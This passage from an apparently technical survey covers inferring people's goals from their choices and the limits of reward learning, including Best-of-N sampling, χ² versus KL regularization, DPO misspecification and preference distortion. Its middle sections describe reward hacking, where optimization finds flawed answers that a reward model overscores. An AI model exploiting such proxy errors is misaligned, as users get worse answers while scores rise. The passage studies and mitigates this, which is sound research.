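People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that can't come from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

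An observer might naturally assume that people usually do better than chance by their own standards. This rules out a person who always picks the worst option, but not one who values whatever they do, because that person never makes a mistake. To rule out the second person, the observer might also assume that goals concern outcomes, such as hours spent on an activity, and stay the same from one situation to the next.

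An observer could also assume that people act well in particular circumstances, such as familiar tasks with quick feedback, then learn their goals there and use them to study their biases elsewhere. This works only if people have the same goals in both settings and do act well in the circumstances the observer chose. Researchers have also assumed specific biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimated their strength together with the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

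The observer could also look for evidence beyond behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. If she calls, she may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her calculation differs between the two cases, so someone who could inspect it could tell which goal she has.

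This requires knowing what the parts of the calculation stand for, which is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that she is honest and understands her own motives.

### Estimating tolerance and caution in operations research

Operations researchers have mostly tried to estimate one behavioural trait at a time. For tolerance of suboptimal choices, they can use Aswani's method or the bounded-rationality loss, though the latter tends to treat consistent lapses as preferences.

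*Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how cautious a decision-maker is under uncertainty. The decision-maker has historical data on an uncertain quantity, such as errors in forecasts of electricity demand, but doesn't fully trust it, and so looks for a plan that keeps the risk of breaking a limit low under every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the data. A larger distance means more caution.

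The observer knows the costs, the constraints and the historical data, and sees the optimal plan. Li and colleagues write down the KKT conditions with the radius as an unknown and look for the largest radius that fits, up to a preset maximum. They show that this recovers the true radius exactly when two conditions hold:

- The true radius is small enough that the data still matter. Beyond a certain point, the decision-maker is already preparing for every possible distribution, so more caution changes nothing.
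- The risk constraint binds. If it has slack, a more cautious person would have made the same plan.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated power network, where the data stopped mattering once the radius reached about 0.40. The method recovered every radius they tried from 0 to 0.2. It failed when they made the decision-maker more cautious by setting the radius above 0.40, tripled line capacity so that the risk constraint no longer bound, or reduced the data from 25 samples to 15. Each time it failed, it returned the preset maximum of 100, which is a useful warning. But they note that if the constraint has slack, the method can also return a radius that is too large but below the maximum, which gives no such warning.

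On a model of New York's grid with 335 generators, the method recovered the radius in all 48 hourly tests. The researchers had generated the plans for these tests with the same optimization model and a radius they chose, so the results show that the calculation works at a realistic scale, but not that real operators plan this way.

Li and colleagues suggest estimating unknown costs together with the radius by also penalizing the costs' distance from a prior guess, but they don't prove that this recovers either one. The difficulty is the same as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, on a smaller scale. Take the person who books (3, 0.2) to allow for delays. If the observer knows that the weights are (0.7, 0.3), they can infer a safety margin of exactly 4/3.2 − 1, or 25%. If the weights are unknown, the same booking could come from a person who has no safety margin and sees no value in the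 second activity.

Each of these methods avoids the impossibility result by making a strong normative assumption. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that the person chooses perfectly given how cautious they are.

### Why good predictions are still possible

The guarantees about future decisions do not contradict any of these negative results, because an inferred reward can be wrong and still predict decisions perfectly. Skalse and Abate's observer always returns a reward that reproduces the person's policy exactly under the assumed model. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy before inference starts.

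Forecasting works in these cases because the observer uses the same wrong model twice. In the habit example, the observer uses the Boltzmann rule to infer a reward from the person's choices, then uses it again to predict choices from that reward. The errors cancel, and the observer correctly predicts that the person will choose B 60% of the time. But an assistant drops the behavioural model and maximizes the inferred reward. It picks B every time, so the person gets a reward of 0 instead of the 0.4 they would have averaged without help.

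Near-ties have a similar effect. If an observer predicts that someone will choose A over B 49.75% of the time and the true figure is 50.25%, the forecast is off by only half a percentage point, even though the observer has the preference backwards.

The predictive guarantees also average over situations like those in the data, whereas ε-robustness has to hold for every reward in the set.

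## Acting on an inferred objective

An assistant that searches for the best option under an inferred objective can choose one that the records contain no evidence about, however well the objective predicts.

### A new option

In the earlier example, the person chose (3,1), which means θ1 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. A friend now offers to take over a chore, which gives the person time for one more plan, (2,3), with two hours of the first activity and three of the second. The new plan is worth 3 − θ1 and (3,1) is worth 1 + 2θ1, so the new plan is better exactly when θ1 is below 2/3.

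Estimates of 0.6 and 0.75 fit the past choice equally well but lead to opposite advice. If the true weight is 0.6, an assistant that acts on 0.75 keeps (3,1), worth 2.2, and passes up an option worth 2.4.

A more careful assistant would consider the whole consistent set and compute the regret of each decision at its two ends:

| Decision | Regret if θ1 = 0.5 | Regret if θ1 = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
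| Keep (3,1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch to (2,3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minimizing the worst-case regret means keeping (3,1). This is the wrong decision if θ1 is 0.6, but the regret is then only 0.2, and it is at most 0.5 for any weight in the range. An assistant that may randomize can reduce the worst-case expected regret to 1/3 by switching with probability 1/3.

Other cautious rules can disagree with this one. An assistant that compared the plans by their lowest possible value instead of their largest regret would find a tie, because that value is 2 for both. Asking the person which plan they prefer would be simpler, and the answer would settle the decision even though θ1 would remain uncertain.

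The limit of 0.5 also holds only if the consistent set contains the true weight. In the hidden-limit example, the person chose (3,1) only because the second activity closed early, and their true weight was 0.3. For them the new plan is worth 2.7 and the old one 1.6, so the cautious rule loses 1.1, more than twice the limit.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Reward models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a language model can produce a huge number of answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a base model that writes answers to a prompt and an imperfect reward model that scores them. It measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² over answers from the base model, which is roughly what training on such answers keeps low.

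Suppose 90% of the base model's answers are ordinary and worth 0.5, and 9% are good and worth 0.9. The remaining 1% contain a flaw that makes them worthless, but the reward model gives them a score of 1. It scores everything else correctly, so ε² is only 0.01. Best-of-N sampling then gives these results:

| N | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
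| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A little optimization helps, because good answers are more common than flawed ones. With more optimization, the search almost always finds a flawed answer. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling can deteriorate this way once N passes a critical size. They also observed this decline on a set of mathematical word problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

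How much harm a given ε² permits depends on *coverage*. To compare the base model with a better policy π\*, Huang and colleagues define

C = Σ π\*(y)² / π0(y),

where the sum runs over all answers y, and π0(y) is the probability that the base model writes y. If π\* always gives one particular answer, and the base model gives it with probability p, then C is 1/p.

They prove that no method of choosing among the base model's answers can guarantee a regret below

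¼·√(C·ε²)

for every true reward and every reward model with that error, as long as C is at least 16. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, some case therefore has a regret of at least 0.25. An answer that appears with probability p adds only p times its squared error to the average. The error on that answer can then be as large as ε/√p, which equals √(C·ε²).

There is also an upper limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the scores under any policy is at most √(C·ε²), with C calculated for that policy. The regret of a chosen policy π against π\* is therefore at most

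(score of π\* − score of π) + √(C(π\*)·ε²) + √(C(π)·ε²).

Low error leads to low regret if the chosen policy scores about as well as π\* and the base model covers both policies. Optimization makes the first term small but can make the last one very large. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces ε² without changing C, and these comparisons give no information about answers the base model never writes. Comparing answers from the optimized system addresses the problem more directly.

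The error can also come from a correlation that later stops holding, as with the reward model that chose a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to correlate with it in the data. Optimizing the mixture can produce more of the feature without making the answers more acceptable.

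### How much regularization helps

Developers usually limit optimization by penalizing a policy for moving away from the base model. The standard penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the new policy's answers. An alternative is the *χ² divergence*, which equals C − 1.

The KL and χ² divergences differ greatly for rare answers. A policy that always gives an answer with a base probability of one in a hundred has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² divergence of 99. At one in a million, they are 13.8 and about a million. Between these two cases, the possible error in the score grows from 10ε to 1,000ε. The square root of the χ² divergence grows at the same rate, but the KL divergence grows far more slowly, so a fixed KL penalty may not offset a large error on a rare answer.

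Huang and colleagues apply χ² regularization when the system selects an answer. Their method samples answers and accepts or rejects them so that rare, highly scored ones can't dominate the selection. They prove that it achieves the best possible regret in their framework and doesn't get worse as the number of sampled answers, N, grows.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar penalty using worst-case reasoning, as in the new-option example. They consider every reward that has a given correlation q with an available "proxy" reward under a reference policy, then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards.

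If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a new policy improves the true reward by at least

q·m − √(1 − q²)·√(χ² − m²),

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far it has moved from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives ten answers equally often, and the proxy scores five of them 1 and the other five −1. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.8. A policy that chooses equally often among the five high-scoring answers has m = 1 and χ² = 1, so the true reward is certain to rise by 0.8. A policy that always gives the same high-scoring answer also has m = 1, so it looks equally good to a developer who sees only the proxy reward. But its χ² is 9, and the guaranteed change in its true reward is 0.8 − 0.6·√8, or about −0.9, because that answer could be much worse than the other four.

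The bound applies only to policies that do only what the reference policy sometimes does. For other policies, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward could be. The developer also has to choose q, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version rules out many implausible worst cases, but it also assumes that the features are right.

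In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that also penalizes the χ² divergence. This is partly expected, since they trained the policies for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations. The earlier method comes from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which found that penalizing changes in the states and actions a policy visits worked better than penalizing changes in its actions alone. In those tests, results also depended less on the penalty's strength with χ² than with KL.

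Calculating the KL penalty can also introduce an error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses clipping, which cuts off extreme values of the log ratio in the penalty. Clipping changes the objective, so the resulting bias can remain however many prompts and answers the developer samples.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) combines the two steps of RLHF, estimating a reward and optimizing it. If η is the strength of the KL penalty and the policy can take any form, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

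r(y) = η·log(π(y)/π0(y)) + a constant.

Every policy therefore implies a reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. In effect, it solves an inverse problem in which the language model is the observed solution and the candidate rewards are those that some version of the model could imply.

A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the true reward usually lies outside this family. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also identifies the model's ability to represent the optimal policy as DPO's key assumption. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the true reward is outside the family, DPO finds the closest reward within it, with "closest" weighted by how often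 each pair of answers appears in the data.

One example has three responses worth 2, 3 and 1. The base policy chooses each with probability 1/3, and training can change only one number, t, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1. The policy can therefore make the first response more or less likely than the second, but the third response's probability always lies between theirs.

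Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises t, which also makes the second and best response rarer. With η = 1 and unlimited data from the Bradley–Terry model, the results are:

| Policy | First (worth 2) | Second (worth 3) | Third (worth 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
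| DPO, mostly first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Training made the policy in the second row worse than the base policy. The base policy gives every response equally often, so poor coverage did not cause this. RLHF avoids the failure here because it first learns a separate score for each response, then looks for the best policy the model can express. But this requires a reward model accurate enough to supply those scores.

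*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this kind of error from errors caused by preferences that no score could represent and by too little data. It measures how often DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and notes that high accuracy on this measure doesn't guarantee better answers. In the example, the policy in the second row agrees with 73% of the comparisons between the first and third responses, the highest rate possible when people choose according to Bradley–Terry, even though its average reward fell.

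Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that gives each recorded answer an extra adjustable term. These terms can change the reward only in ways that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution when the KL penalty is strong. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example makes the true reward (1, 2, 0). AuxDPO can split this into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which rewards the first two responses equally. The extra terms absorb the second part, and the policy moves in the right direction.

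AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on a general set of preferences, the largest model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on an exam covering many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. These results fit the theory, although AuxDPO's extra terms might also help for reasons unrelated to misspecification.

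*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different safeguard. Its estimates remain consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified, but this isn't guaranteed if both are wrong. A developer who knows which policy generated the answers can therefore use a wrong model of how people choose and still get consistent estimates.

### When people want different things

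When people have different preferences, a single fitted reward describes what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user", even if the reward model is flexible and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. They ask whether optimizing for this user at least produces answers that are good on average for real users.

Suppose 30% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. If β = 5, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks B 73% of the time. B wins 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, but its average value is only 0.14, compared with 0.30 for A. The first group cares five times as much, but this only modestly increases how often they choose their favourite, because a choice probability can't exceed 100%.

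Gölz and colleagues define the *distortion* of a method as the best achievable average value divided by the average value it achieves, in the worst case over all populations. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. This holds with unlimited data, because populations with very different average values can produce identical comparison rates.

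A second comparison from the same person can reveal some of the missing information about how people's preferences differ. In the example, if each person answers twice independently, about 35% choose A both times, compared with about 24% if everyone had the same mild preference for B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proposes a training method for data that pairs each comparison with another from the same user.

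*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion without fitting a reward. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other allowed mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. It would still choose B in the example above, but its loss never exceeds the unavoidable factor.

RLHF can do much worse. Suppose almost all the data are comparisons with a third answer, C. For 97% of people, A is worth 0.2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. With β = 5, B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, so B gets a higher score than A. If the base model almost never writes C and training must stay close to that model, the choice is effectively between A and B. RLHF chooses B, although A is worth more than six times as much on average. Nash learning chooses A, which wins 71% of direct comparisons with B.

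The gap grows quickly as people choose more consistently (higher β). If β = 10, A is worth 0.1 to the majority, and the minority is one person in 5,000, then A is about 500 times as valuable as B. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the base model writes. They study RLHF with a limit on extreme reward scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β·B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the base model. If the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of a thousand, B ≈ 7. If they match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The extreme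 examples are therefore less worrying for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, though comparisons still lose information about how much people care.

Sometimes no reward can represent the majority's preferences. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population, since people who all agree never produce a cycle, but it suggests that cycles may be common where opinions vary widely.

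A system that has information about its users doesn't need to give everyone the same answers. If half of users want only A and half want only B, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that depends on the user's group can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. The method achieves the optimal distortion bound within every group, and the amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, although small groups require more.

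In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If knowing someone's group doesn't help predict what they want, the worst-case bound does not improve.

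### Guarantees that do not require the true objective

In Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, the learner aims only to do as well as the expert, so it doesn't need the true weights. It looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's. If w is the unknown weight vector, with length at most 1, and the learner's totals μ are within a distance ε of the expert's totals μE, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

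|w·μ − w·μE| ≤ ε.

The two policies are therefore almost equally valuable whatever the weights are. This holds even in the hidden-limit example, where an assistant that reproduces (3,1) gives the person the same 1.6 they got on their own, although inferring their weights from that choice would get them backwards. But an assistant that only matches the person will never suggest the new plan worth 2.7.

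To do better than the person without knowing the weights, the assistant needs an option that is at least as good in every feature. The outperformance method of Kitaoka looks for weights that lead to such an option by minimizing the loss

max over y in X of θ·y − max over y in X with y ≥ x of θ·y,

where x is the person's decision and y ≥ x means that y has at least as much of every component. The loss is zero exactly when at least one of the best decisions under θ is also at least as good as x in every component.

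In the earlier example, lapses lead a person to (3,0) and (2.5,1) instead of (3,1). The suboptimality loss on these two records totals 1 − θ1/2 when θ1 is at least 0.5, so it is lowest at θ1 = 1. Those weights give the second activity no value, and an assistant that used them might recommend (3,0), one of the person's mistakes. The outperformance loss is zero for every θ1 from 0.5 to 1, and any value strictly between 0.5 and 1 leads the assistant to recommend (3,1).

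This loss is even less informative about what the person wants. In the four-hour example, equal weights give a loss of zero for any decision, because the person can always fill the remaining time, and all ways of filling it are equally good under those weights. Kitaoka proves that equal weights always give a loss of zero for a class of problems. A loss of zero also doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement, since the solver may return a tied decision that is worse than the person's in some component.

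The loss is harder to minimize than the suboptimality loss because it isn't convex, so standard search methods can stop at a local minimum that isn't global. A point where the loss is zero must still be a global minimum, since the loss can't be negative.

The theory relies on a *realizability* assumption: some weights have a unique best decision that matches or exceeds the person's in every component, in practically every situation. Suppose a method finds weights that do this for all N records. With probability at least 1 − β, the probability that they fail in a new situation is then at most

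(2/N)·(d·log2(2e·N·K²/d) + log2(2/β)),

where d is the number of weights and K is the largest number of different decisions the solver could return in any one situation. With d = 10, K = 5 and β = 0.05, the bound is 29% for 1,000 records and 0.4% for 100,000. K can grow exponentially with d when each component is a yes-or-no choice, which adds a term proportional to d²/N. Kitaoka also proves that no general bound for such weights can shrink much faster than 1/N.

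One set of experiments simulated people who pack items into a limited space and sometimes take one too few of an item. With the simplest search method, the outperformance loss led to weights that matched or beat all 20 recorded decisions in 76% to 98% of runs, depending on the number of items. The suboptimality loss did so in at most 16%. The simulation satisfied the realizability assumption by design, but the outperformance loss also did better on real data about which papers researchers cited. With the same search method, it did better in 92 of 100 runs on one collection of papers and 81 of 100 on another.

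These tests mainly measured the shortfall on the same 20 records used to choose the weights. They show that the new loss finds suitable weights more often, but not how well those weights work in new situations.

### When the list of features is wrong

A plan that matches or outperforms the person's own on every listed feature can still leave them worse off if the list omits something they value. Suppose the person with θ1 = 0.6 could stay out an hour longer, which makes (3,2) possible. This plan is at least as good as (3,1) in both activities, so an assistant whose model includes only those activities recommends it. The extra hour is worth 0.4. If the person values the hour of sleep it replaces at 0.9, they end up 0.5 worse off.

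A learner that matches the expert's feature totals can fail in the same way. A self-driving car might match a careful driver's journey times and fuel use while passing much closer to cyclists. If the missing feature has weight w and the learner changes that feature's total by Δ, the person's value changes by w·Δ, and the guarantee doesn't limit Δ. The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues for known features has the same weakness, because it doesn't consider rewards that depend on unlisted features.

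Adding features gives better protection but makes improvement harder. With sleep on the list, (3,2) no longer counts as an improvement on (3,1). An alternative can fall short on any feature, so a long enough list may leave nothing that improves on the person's decision. Each new feature also raises d, which increases the amount of data the bound requires.

Some decisions have no suitable weights even when the list is complete. Suppose the only options are the packages (3,0), (1,1) and (0,3), and the person chooses (1,1) because they like balance. Neither of the other packages is at least as good in both activities. But for any nonnegative weights that sum to one, the better of those two packages is worth at least 1.5, while (1,1) is worth 1. The realizability assumption then fails, and the assistant will recommend giving up one activity completely whichever such weights it uses.
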